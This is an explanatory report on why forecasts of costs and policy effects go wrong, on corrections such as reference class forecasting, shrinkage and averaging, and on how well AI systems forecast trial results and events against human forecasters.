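Small risks add up quickly in a connected system. A shared file might have three programs that depend on it directly, each with three dependents of its own, and each of those with three more, making 39 programs in all. If a fault passes along each link half the time, a programmer who considers only the direct dependents will expect 1.5 broken programs. The expected number across all 39 is 3 × ½ + 9 × ¼ + 27 × ⅛, or about 7.

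The Ericsson developers made this kind of error when they foresaw only 30 of the 94 classes that changed. Mapping the links better would only partly solve the problem. The developers in Shihab's study had recorded the connections between their changes but still rated many connected changes as safe, although nearly a quarter of them introduced a bug.

### Choosing the option that looks best

Honest estimates can lead to disappointment even without psychological bias, as in the earlier bridge design example. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this affects anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value.

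In the simplest case, an agency has *n* proposals that all have the same true value, μ. Its analysts estimate the value of proposal *i* as μ + σZᵢ, where σ is the typical size of their errors and the Zᵢ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The agency picks the proposal with the highest estimate.

1. The largest of the *n* draws is below a value *z* only if all of them are. The probability of that is Φ(z)ⁿ, where Φ(z) is the probability that a single draw is below *z*.
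2. Differentiating gives the probability density of the largest draw, nφ(z)Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹, where φ is the density of a single draw.
3. The mean of the largest draw is therefore mₙ = ∫ z nφ(z)Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz.
4. The winning estimate averages μ + σmₙ, but the proposal is worth only μ, so the expected disappointment is σmₙ.

| Number of proposals | Expected disappointment (multiples of σ) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
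| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |

*Optimizer's curse*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the three-option case from Smith and Winkler's paper.

If ten proposals would each save £10 million, and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of £2 million, the highest estimate averages 10 + 2 × 1.54, or about £13.1 million. An agency that picks the proposal with the highest estimate will therefore save about £3.1 million less than it expected, on average. It would avoid overestimating the savings only if all ten errors were negative, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance.

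The curse is weaker when some options really are better than others, because luck then plays a smaller part in the choice. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a simulation error behind some of their published figures, and the corrected results still showed this pattern. An error that affects every estimate equally, such as a wrong price for steel, does not change which option is chosen, but it adds disappointment that the formula leaves out.

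### Learning from inflated results

Journals select similarly when they prefer to publish studies that found an effect. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos compared their 126 nudge-unit trials, which included the failures, with nudge trials in academic journals. The average nudge increased take-up by 8.7 percentage points in the journals and 1.4 points in the nudge units. Selective publication, made worse by small trials, accounted for about 70% of the difference. Differences between the nudges accounted for most of the rest.

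Someone who took the journal results at face value would therefore expect about six times the effect that a government nudge unit gets. The forecasters in that study expected about 5 points, between the two figures. They may have read the journals and discounted the results too little.

The problem extends well beyond nudges. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that the median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in repeat experiments. The researchers had repeated only positive results, so they expected some decline even if nobody had done anything wrong. Forecasters who read the same journals also see mostly positive results, so they need to allow for the same decline.

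### When people respond to the change

The sociologist Robert Merton (1936), in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, pointed out that a prediction can change the behaviour it describes. His example was Karl Marx's forecast that workers would become steadily poorer. Socialists spread the idea, and workers organized to bargain collectively, which slowed the decline Marx had predicted.

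The economist Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, made a related criticism of the statistical models that governments used to choose economic policies. A model fitted to past data describes how people behaved under the old policy, and a new policy gives them reasons to behave differently. In older data, for example, high inflation tended to go with low unemployment, so a government might have expected to create jobs by letting inflation rise. But once workers and firms expect inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the gain in jobs fades. Inflation and unemployment rose together in the United States in the 1970s, as one would expect from this argument, although a jump in oil prices also contributed.

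The direction of the error depends on whether people help the policy work or find ways around it. Among the regulations described earlier, one cost much less than expected because farmers took precautions. Another cost less and was less effective than expected because firms failed to comply.

### Why no single correction works

| Cause | Forecast of benefits | Forecast of cost or time | Forecast of scope |
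|---|---|---|---|
| Planning from one case | Too high | Too low | No clear direction |
| Overlooked links | Can be wrong either way | Too low | Too small |
| Choosing the best-looking option | Too high | Too low | No clear direction |
| Learning from inflated results | Too high | No clear direction | No clear direction |
| People's responses | Can be wrong either way | Often too high for regulations | Can be wrong either way |

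The table fits most of the errors in earlier audits, though fitting a known pattern is easier than predicting a new one. Railway planners underestimate costs because they work on one project at a time and compete with other projects for funds. Regulators overestimate the cost of their rules because firms look for cheaper ways to comply.

Forecasters may have underestimated AI progress because of anchoring, which Kahneman and Tversky describe as adjusting too little from a starting figure. None of the causes above explains this error, but anchoring matches Todd's account of forecasts that fell between the old trend and the new one. Halving every forecast would have improved those about nudges but worsened those about AI progress.

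### Averaging several forecasters

If forecasters share an error *b*, and their individual errors are independent with a standard deviation of *s*, the expected squared error of the average of *n* forecasts is

b² + s²/n

With b = 3 percentage points and s = 6, a single forecaster's typical error (the square root of this figure) is 6.7 points. It falls to 4.0 with five forecasters and 3.3 with 20, but it cannot fall below 3 however many there are. Most of the benefit comes from the first few people, as in the studies of policy forecasts.

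In the typing experiment, DellaVigna and Pope found that the typical expert's forecast missed by 8% of the average score, while the average of the experts' forecasts missed by 5%. Averaging just five experts gave much of this improvement. Averaging also improved the ranking of the schemes, raising the correlation with the actual order from about 0.4 for an individual to about 0.8 for a group. The 762 online workers were much less accurate than the experts about the scores themselves, but their average forecast ranked the schemes better, with a correlation of 0.95 compared with 0.83 for the experts' average, so a team that only needs to know which option to try first may not need experts.

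Averaging forecasts doesn't always help. For some of the 15 schemes, most experts were closer to the result than their average was. Averaging also helps less when forecasters have similar opinions. The guesses of 15 A/B testing practitioners, for example, together carried only about as much information as two independent guesses.

Scope forecasts are lists rather than numbers, so they need a different method. A team could pool its members' lists of affected programs. In Tóth's experiment, programmers and algorithms together listed 118 dependencies, while no single programmer found more than 39. A pooled list can include more of the real effects, but it also includes every member's false alarms.

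### Starting from similar projects

Kahneman and Tversky advised planners to ask "how long do such projects usually last?" before thinking about what might go wrong with their own. Flyvbjerg and others developed this advice into reference class forecasting for infrastructure.

1. The planner collects similar projects that have finished.
2. The planner works out how far each one exceeded its budget.
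3. The planner raises the new budget according to how much risk the funder will accept. If half of past roads overran by more than 15% and a fifth by more than 40%, a funder who accepts a 50% risk adds 15%, and one who accepts a 20% risk adds 40%.

The UK government made the method mandatory for large projects in 2003. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* requires the adjustment to come from statistics on similar projects. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compares British projects from before and after the change, and also looks at American projects whose planners did not use the method.

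| Projects | Average overrun | Share within budget | Intended share within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in the UK, before | 38% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 39 in the UK, after | 5% | 62% | 50% |
| 68 in the US, without the method | 8% | 53% | 70% |

The fall from 38% to 5% probably overstates the effect of reference class forecasting. The earlier figure comes from a different study that covered many kinds of public project, while 35 of the 39 later projects were roads, which tend to have smaller overruns. The American projects did not use the method, and their overrun was also far below 38%.

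The comparison with the United States is more informative, but American budgets include a larger safety margin. When Park adjusted the British budgets to the same standard, British projects came in 5% under budget on average and American ones 8% over. That suggests an effect of about 12 percentage points, if nothing else about the two countries explains the gap. Park could not include cancelled projects, and measured overruns only from when officials approved construction, after much of the cost increase had already happened.

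British railways show a similar result. According to the Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note*, costs rose by an average of only 7% once planners had added the standard adjustments and contingency funds.

The method corrected the average much better than it predicted individual projects. The British projects in Park's sample ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. Generous budgets can also change behaviour, as Merton would have expected. Park notes that managers may spend a contingency fund simply because they have it, and that planners may submit lower estimates if they know someone will raise them.

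Kahneman and Flyvbjerg disagreed about whether the method could work against deliberate understatement. Flyvbjerg expected it to do little where politics was the main cause. Kahneman thought it would still help if an independent body did the check, because past results don't depend on what a promoter says. Park sees the British record as support for Kahneman, but Park can't tell from the data which errors were lies and which were honest mistakes.

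Adjusting the budgets may not lead to better project choices. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles and found mixed but generally favourable results. One of the less favourable studies looked at 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. Reference class forecasting would have stopped some dams that lost money, but also some worthwhile ones, and would not have improved the projects' overall economic performance.

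### Shrinking a forecast

Adding a standard percentage to every budget ignores what the forecaster knows about the particular case. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a way to keep that knowledge while giving it less weight:

corrected forecast = class average + ρ × (forecast − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between the forecaster's past predictions and the results. If the forecaster has no skill, ρ is 0 and the best forecast is the class average. If ρ is 1, the forecast needs no correction.

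Few people know their own ρ, so Kahneman and Tversky suggested estimating it as roughly 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the share of pairs that a forecaster can rank correctly. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and similar books average 4,000. If the editor can tell which of two books will sell better 80% of the time, ρ is about 0.6, and the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies.

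The same calculation works for a policy. Suppose experts forecast that a development programme will raise school attendance by 0.30 SD, and similar programmes average 0.12 SD. Otis found that single experts ranked 65% of policy pairs correctly, while the average forecast of ten experts ranked 82% correctly. Forecasts also tend to be about 0.10 SD too high, so it makes sense to subtract that amount before shrinking the forecast towards the 0.12 SD average.

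| | One expert | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate ρ | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Original forecast | 0.30 SD | 0.30 SD |
| After shrinking only | 0.17 SD | 0.24 SD |
| After subtracting 0.10, then shrinking | 0.14 SD | 0.17 SD |

These results are rough because they combine figures from different studies. Vivalt suggests cutting forecasts of treatment effects by about half, which would give a similar result here, 0.15 SD.

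Shrinkage also corrects the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian estimates, which shrink unreliable figures more than reliable ones, as Kessler's formula does for A/B tests. In the example of the ten equal proposals, the true values are all the same, so the winning estimate should be shrunk all the way back to £10 million. To do this, an agency would have to know the average value of such proposals.

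Shrinking estimates toward the average can change which option looks best when some estimates are more reliable than others. If a class of programmes averages 0.10 SD, a forecast of 0.40 SD for a new idea, with a ρ of 0.2, shrinks to 0.16 SD. A forecast of 0.25 SD for a familiar idea, with a ρ of 0.8, shrinks to 0.22 SD, which makes the familiar idea the better choice.

Correcting an inflated forecast can also change which policies people support. Bowen describes research in which policymakers were less willing to back an effective carbon tax if they could choose a nudge as well. When the researchers told them how little the nudge would achieve, support moved back towards the tax.

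The main drawback of shrinkage is that it almost never predicts an exceptional result. It would have lowered any early forecast that Bing's new ad headlines would earn more than $100 million a year. Kahneman and Tversky replied to this objection that forecasters can identify a few exceptional cases only by wrongly picking many others. That is a good argument when a false alarm is expensive, but a company that can test an idea in a few days may prefer to follow up some extreme forecasts.

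Shrinking the forecast doesn't make the outcome much more certain. Under standard assumptions, the range of likely results for one case is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for its class. When ρ is 0.4, it is 92% as wide.

### Training and feedback

When people estimate a figure as a range, the range is usually much too narrow. Kahneman and Tversky report that when people gave ranges they were 98% sure of, the true figure typically fell outside them more than a quarter of the time. Telling people to widen their ranges made little difference.

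Weather forecasters were an exception. Their ranges for the next day's temperature contained the actual temperature about as often as they should have. They make similar forecasts every day and soon see the results, so they can learn how often a given pattern leads to a given result.

Formal training improves forecasts modestly. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, Chang and colleagues (2016) gave some participants in a four-year series of forecasting tournaments less than an hour of training in skills such as using base rates. Their Brier scores were 6–11% better than an untrained control group's. But the tournaments mostly asked whether world events would happen, which forecasters could eventually check. Someone who forecasts the effect of a law may never find out what would have happened without it. The programmers in METR's first trial recorded how long every task took and still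 wrongly believed that AI had sped them up.

People who run many trials can get better feedback, because they see the failures that journals leave out. In an early version of their study, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) described nudge practitioners as almost perfectly calibrated. But Bowen found that even the forecasters who had run the most trials overestimated the effects. Both findings could be right, because DellaVigna and Linos grouped forecasters by occupation, while Bowen grouped them by number of trials.

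### Giving more weight to accurate people

In the typing experiment, as on the prediction platform, past accuracy predicted how well people forecast better than credentials did. DellaVigna and Pope found that full professors and highly cited researchers were, if anything, less accurate than their colleagues, although the experts had expected the opposite. Accuracy on one scheme was a better guide to accuracy on the others. Non-experts who were 100 points closer on one scheme were about 30 points closer on the rest, but among academics the advantage was only 9 points.

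DellaVigna and Pope selected forecasters using a trial question and measures of effort and confidence. The top fifth of undergraduates and PhD students were 15% more accurate than the academic experts. Selecting academics the same way helped much less.

Confidence is useful for comparing one person's forecasts, but not for comparing forecasters. Vivalt reports that the same forecaster tends to be slightly more accurate when more confident, but that the most confident forecasters are less accurate overall. DellaVigna and Vivalt use this kind of information to shrink forecasts and give more weight to those likely to be accurate.

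A good forecasting record may not carry over to a new subject. Giving superforecasters extra weight on AI benchmarks because of their general record would have produced less accurate forecasts than relying on specialists.

### When nothing similar has happened before

Reference classes and shrinkage both require people to decide which past cases count as similar. A narrow class may contain too few projects to be reliable, while the projects in a broad one may have little in common. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of a building project in which reference class forecasting beat two other methods only when the past projects were similar enough. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* reports that the method was inaccurate for a very large public scheme called the Signalling Programme.

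Kahneman and Tversky recognized that some questions, such as when researchers would find a cure for leukaemia, have hardly any relevant past cases. They suggested changing the question to make comparison easier. For example, a forecaster can compare the percentage by which two very different inventions went over budget, even if their costs are not comparable. This works for budgets because developers of very different products make similar planning mistakes. It is less promising for downstream effects, because knowing the number of past surprises does little to help a forecaster predict what the next one will be.

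A new kind of change can also make a good reference class misleading. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 25 years, which suggests about a 4% chance of a solution in any given year. The leading forecasters who gave AI a 5% chance of solving one in 2026 were close to that base rate. Averaging their forecasts or shrinking them towards the historical record would have left them just as wrong, because the record came from a period when only people were working on the problems.

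## Do AI systems predict effects better than people?

AI systems can forecast the results of some trials about as well as groups of people, and the newest models may do better. Researchers have rarely given people and current models the same questions about effects, so it is hard to be more definite. Direct comparisons are more common for questions about whether an event will happen, on which the best AI systems have roughly caught up with expert forecasters.

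### Forecasts from trial plans

Vivalt gave six language models the public plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomized trials, and asked the models to predict the effects. The 1,459 questions came from 36 papers on subjects ranging from AI tutoring in schools to property tax appeals.

Vivalt could use only 862 of the questions, from 21 papers, to test the newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's median absolute error was 0.053 SD, compared with 0.082 SD for always predicting the average effect in the other papers. The table gives mean squared errors for the same 21 papers, weighted equally. The corrected column subtracts the noise in the trials and covers the 538 questions for which this was possible.

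| Forecast | Mean squared error | Corrected for trial noise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Zero | 0.040 | 0.038 |

After the correction, GPT-6 Astra's squared error was 62% lower than the error from always forecasting zero. It was barely lower than that of Opus 4.6, an older model, so progress on this task may have slowed.

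Vivalt also tried a more demanding comparison, using older studies of 47 combinations of policy and outcome, such as the effect of cash transfers on school enrolment. A statistical average of similar studies predicted each study's result with a squared error of 0.035, after an adjustment for the larger effects in the older data. GPT-6 Astra's error was lower, at 0.021, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

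The models also gave ranges meant to contain 80% of the results. For five of the six models, the ranges contained 75–83%, whereas people's ranges are usually much too narrow. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so a ministry could use the width of the ranges to decide which proposals most need a trial.

#### Guarding against leaked answers

A model that had seen a paper's results during training would look like a brilliant forecaster. Vivalt took three main precautions.

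1. The results had to become public after the date when, according to its developer, the model's knowledge ends. For GPT-6 Astra, that was 30 April 2026.
2. Vivalt searched for earlier mentions in seminar abstracts, slides and news reports, and dropped the whole paper if any of its results had come out early.
3. The models had no internet access while forecasting, and Vivalt asked them to report any results they remembered.

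The models recalled some results from papers that Vivalt had excluded because their results had been disclosed early, but none from the papers in the study. Vivalt then removed the most accurately forecast papers, in case those were the ones that had leaked. Even with ten of the 21 gone, GPT-6 Astra's forecasts for the remaining papers were more accurate than predicting the average effect.

The plans for three of the 21 papers contained legitimate clues because they reported findings from a small pilot study. These papers supplied 611 of the 862 questions. Leaving them out raises GPT-6 Astra's squared error only slightly, from 0.021 to 0.023, because each paper counts equally, however many questions it supplied.

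#### How would people have done?

Vivalt did not ask people to forecast the same questions, so the study does not directly compare AI with people. Indirect comparisons suggest that the AI would have done well. GPT-6 Astra easily beat a forecast of zero in Vivalt's study, while behavioural scientists had larger errors than a forecast of zero in the gym, flu and nudge-unit trials that Bowen reanalysed. But zero is an unusually good forecast for nudges, and some of the effects in Vivalt's study were large, so zero was probably easier to beat there.

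The human forecasts that Evans and colleagues collected were too high by a mean of 0.10 SD, even after averaging across forecasters. Their mean absolute error must be at least that large, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in a mean error but not in a mean absolute error. GPT-6 Astra's mean absolute error was 0.098 SD. This suggests that people were no more accurate than the model, if the two sets of studies were equally hard to forecast. They may not have been, because researchers seem to collect human forecasts more often when a result is surprising.

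### Simulating the participants

The closest thing to a direct comparison of AI systems with people is *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026). They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had a model play the participants instead of asking it for the size of each effect.

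Suppose an experiment tests whether reading about flood damage makes people more willing to support a carbon tax. To predict the result, a researcher describes a person to the model, adds the passage about floods, and asks how that person would answer. The researcher repeats this for many kinds of people, with and without the passage. The predicted effect is the difference between the two average answers.

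Predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4 correlated strongly with the actual effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation remained high for studies that hadn't been published or posted online before GPT-4's training data ended, so memory doesn't explain the result. A pooled forecast is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts in it, so GPT-4 was probably better than a typical person at ranking these effects. GPT-4 is an old model, first released in 2023.

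GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects, as people do. Its estimates would need to be scaled down before anyone used them to decide whether a policy was worth its cost.

The researchers also tested predictions of 606 effects from 15 megastudies. The correlations were lower, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Survey experiments may suit a language model particularly well because they often measure what people say straight after reading something, rather than later behaviour such as going to the gym the next month.

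#### Correcting simulated answers with human data

Some companies hope to replace real users with simulated ones in A/B tests. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Spotify researchers Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) worked out when this could give the right answer. Simulated users don't have to behave exactly like people, provided the company can correct their behaviour using human data. The approach adapts a method from medicine, where researchers may use an early measurement such as tumour size to estimate a drug's effect on survival.

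Let S be what a simulated user does and Y what a person does. In the standard version of the method, the analyst first uses human data to estimate h(s) = E(Y | S = s), the average human outcome for each simulated one. The predicted effect on people is then

E[h(S) | new version] − E[h(S) | old version]

For example, suppose simulated purchases rise from 10% to 14%. If each extra percentage point of simulated purchases has corresponded to 0.3 points of real purchases in the past, the predicted effect on people is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 percentage points.

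This works under two conditions, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy means that the simulated behaviour captures everything about the change that affects people. A slow-loading page could violate it, because people get tired of waiting and the screenshot given to a model doesn't show the delay. Comparability means that the relationship between simulated and human behaviour is the same in the new test as in the earlier data. Persson and colleagues provide a check that can reveal when surrogacy fails, but a company would still need data from real people to make the correction.

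### Picking the winner of an A/B test

AI has done much worse at predicting A/B test results from screenshots. Dooskin, who found that 15 practitioners did no better than chance, also tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash on 330 tests from the same agency's library. For each test, the model compared the two versions of the page and voted 16–20 times, with the image order balanced across votes.

The new version won most of the tests in this library, so the share of correct answers is misleading. Dooskin used Cohen's kappa instead:

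κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of correct answers, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often the model picked each version and how often each version won. A kappa of 0 means no skill and 1 means perfect agreement.

In one batch, the model's votes were unanimous on 33 tests, and it was right about 25 of them, or 76%. But the new version had won 31 of those tests. The model chose the old version six times and was wrong each time, and it also missed the two tests that the old version had won. Random guesses with the same split between new and old would have been right 78% of the time, so the model's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was −0.10.

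| Who picked the winner | Tests | Kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 330, all results | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 150, significant results only | 0.11 | −0.05 to 0.26 |
| 15 practitioners | 50, significant results only | −0.03 | −0.24 to 0.17 |

The model scored higher than the practitioners, but the intervals overlap and the scores come from different sets of tests. The results don't show that either was better.

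A more expensive model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was no more accurate. The two models agreed with each other much more (κ = 0.74) than either agreed with the results (about 0.2), so asking a second model would have added little. The model's confidence may be somewhat useful. On the half of the tests where the vote was most one-sided, κ was 0.31 for significant results. However, Dooskin examined four cut-offs after seeing the data, and the batch of 33 failed to confirm the strictest one, though it was too small to rule out real skill.

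For changes to software, the evidence is thinner still, because Meta's test of its risk models, described earlier, did not include engineers.

### Questions about events

Researchers have compared AI with people far more often on predicting events, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates, than on predicting effects. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores AI systems against superforecasters on two kinds of question. It generates "dataset" questions automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and takes "market" questions from prediction websites.

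In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Chance could easily explain the difference between superforecasters and the top system, from the company Cassi AI (p = 0.41). Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, the first time the institute had seen this.

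*Not So Fast* (2026), by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes what this shows. It objects that the human forecasts all date from July 2024. The AI systems have answered later questions, so the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare the two. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally do better when they discuss questions and revise their answers.

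The company also complains that the questions suit machines. One "market" question was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which is very different from the problems governments bring to forecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) also reports one superforecaster's concern that there were so many AI entries that one would eventually beat the human score by luck.

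The institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the age of the human forecasts does weaken the comparison.

#### How much comes from the market price?

Good Judgment also suspected AI systems of copying market prices. Forecasters on ForecastBench see a recent market price for each market question, and one model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked how much forecasters added beyond the market price.

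| Forecaster | Score on market questions (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Anyone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| The institute's own test models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| The same test models, not shown the price | 51.5 |

Always answering 50% would score 50, so the institute's test models barely beat that without the price. Even when given the price, they did worse than they would have by copying it. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were given. After allowing for the number of entries tested, Dominus found no entry, including the superforecasters', that had demonstrably beaten the price.

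The superforecasters had also seen the prices, so copying the prices can't explain why an AI system matched the superforecasters. But their score is based on only 57 market questions. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had happened to get questions on which the market is easier to beat, and found that correcting for the mix of questions made almost no difference.

#### Current professionals against current bots

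The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having professionals and AI bots answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score against the professionals, where a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
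| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In summer 2026, ten professionals led the ten-bot team by 0.26 points a question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The professionals' earlier large leads, which Good Judgment cited in July as evidence that people were still ahead, have almost disappeared.

The best people may still forecast better than the best bots, since four of the ten professionals finished above every bot. The choice of bots also mattered a lot, since a team that averaged all 274 scored −12.08. Averaging helps less when most of the extra forecasters are weak.

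A year before publishing *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in an open Metaculus competition, and de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thought they were close to human performance.

Many of the leading systems are specialized products that search for news and combine several models. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. If someone asks an ordinary chatbot to assess a bill, its forecasts may therefore be worse than those on the leaderboards.

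### Why success with events may not carry over to effects

The institute's test models did poorly on market questions when they weren't given the market price, which summarizes what many people believe about an event. Someone assessing a proposed law or a change to a company's website will rarely have a comparable figure. The closest substitute is evidence from similar changes, and there may be none.

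Estimating a law's effect can also require more accuracy than forecasting the outcome it influences. Suppose a model predicts that unemployment will be 5.2% next year, and it turns out to be 5.0%. That is a good forecast, but if a new law reduced unemployment by 0.1 percentage points, the error is twice the law's effect. A model could forecast unemployment well for years without being able to tell whether the law helped.

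Developers can also test a system on thousands of past events and correct its errors, but few laws have effects measured well enough to use in such tests.

Vivalt's results show that AI can predict some effects without a market price, but the conditions were favourable. The models had detailed study plans, and studies with longer plans tended to be easier to forecast. The questions also named the outcome, as in the studies of human forecasters, so the scores don't show whether a model would have thought of that outcome itself.

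### Conditional questions

According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found in about 2025 that AI did worse on conditional questions than on plain ones, and the models didn't seem to entirely understand the idea of a conditional question. In November 2026, experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions, but they expected gradual improvement. They wouldn't guess whether it was better than an average smart person.

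For the institute's newer benchmark, Lee and colleagues tested 24 current models on simulated worlds, which the researchers could replay 1,000 times to estimate the true probability of each outcome. In the strategy game Freeciv, they asked the models a question, revealed one fact about what happened later in the game, and asked the question again.

When the fact changed the true probability by more than 5 percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86–94% of the time. But they moved them by the wrong amount, and on average the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones. The mean squared gap between the forecast and the true probability was 0.119, or a miss of about 34 percentage points. A rule that ignored the fact and used the base rate from other games scored 0.064, or about 25 points, and no model beat it.

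The models also did worse than the base rate on unconditional questions about Freeciv, so their main difficulty may have been forecasting the game rather than handling conditional questions.

The models did better with a simulated epidemic. Lee and colleagues described an outbreak among 5,000 people, said that 25%, 50% or 90% of them would receive a vaccine on day 21, and asked the models to predict the number of new infections. All 23 models that answered every question were more accurate than a forecast that ignored the vaccine. This may have been easier than predicting rival civilizations because epidemics follow a few well-known equations. But only seven of the 24 models were more accurate than those equations when there was no vaccine.

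The epidemic test scored predictions of how many infections would occur after vaccination, so a model could do well on it and still be bad at predicting how many infections vaccination prevented. The benchmark probably also understates what the models can do, because Lee and colleagues generally ran them with as little reasoning as the settings allowed.

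## What goes wrong when human judgement is the ground truth for AI impact assessments?

When a person grades an AI impact assessment and disagrees with it, either the person or the AI may be wrong, but the disagreement always counts against the AI. If the grader is often wrong, the score mostly measures how closely the AI's judgements match the grader's. Such scores can hide large differences between AI systems and sometimes rank them in the wrong order.

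### Yes-or-no predictions

Suppose an AI system predicts whether each of many changes will help or do harm. It is right with probability *a* and the marker is right with probability *h*. Their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to be wrong when the marker is wrong. With only two possible answers, they agree when both are right and also when both are wrong:

agreement = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)

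If a human marker is right 59% of the time, like the people who guessed the winners of A/B tests on GuessTheTest, an AI that is right 90% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.59 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 57.2%. An AI that is right 70% of the time scores 53.6%. The 20-point difference shrinks to 3.6 points, and even a perfect AI would score only 59%.

The table shows results for different levels of marker accuracy. All the inputs are illustrative. The last column shows roughly how many changes each AI would have to assess for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if each AI gets a separate set.

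| Marker's accuracy | Score of the 90% AI | Score of the 70% AI | Gap in points | Changes needed per AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 70% | 20 | 60 |
| 90% | 82% | 66% | 16 | 110 |
| 80% | 74% | 62% | 12 | 230 |
| 70% | 66% | 58% | 8 | 570 |
| 59% | 57.2% | 53.6% | 3.6 | 3,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 40% | 42% | 46% | −4 | The weaker AI wins |

With the 59% marker, telling the two systems apart takes about 50 times as many changes as with a perfect marker. The gap in scores is the true gap multiplied by 2h − 1, where h is the marker's accuracy, so it disappears when the marker is guessing. If the marker's accuracy is below 50%, the better AI gets the lower score. The practitioners in Dooskin's study picked 48.5% of A/B test winners, so they would have been useless as markers for those tests.

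### Rare harms

Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are harmful, and the marker flags 40% of the harmful changes and 5% of the harmless ones. The marker then flags 20 harmful changes and about 48 harmless ones.

| AI system | Precision against the marker | Recall against the marker | True precision | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Copies the marker | 100% | 100% | 30% | 40% |

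The perfect AI flags all 50 harmful changes, but the marker flags only 20 of them, so the other 30 look like false alarms. The marker also flags 48 harmless changes, which look like harms that the AI missed. Scoring by overall agreement doesn't solve the problem, because an AI that never flags anything agrees with the marker on 93.3% of changes, while the perfect AI agrees on 92.3%.

When an AI that makes no mistakes is scored against a human marker, its measured precision always equals the marker's sensitivity, which is the share of real harms the marker catches. Its measured recall equals the marker's precision, which is the share of the marker's harm calls that are correct. The marker's precision depends heavily on how common harm is, so the AI's measured recall does too.

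| Harmful changes per 1,000 | Marker's sensitivity | Marker's specificity | Perfect AI's apparent precision | Perfect AI's apparent recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 95% | 40% | 7% |
| 50 | 40% | 95% | 40% | 30% |
| 200 | 40% | 95% | 40% | 67% |
| 50 | 80% | 95% | 80% | 46% |
| 50 | 40% | 99% | 40% | 68% |

Medical researchers have long dealt with this problem because they often have to judge a new test against an older one that also makes mistakes. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) gives a very similar example, in which a computer's diagnoses look less accurate than they are if researchers assume that the physician is always right.

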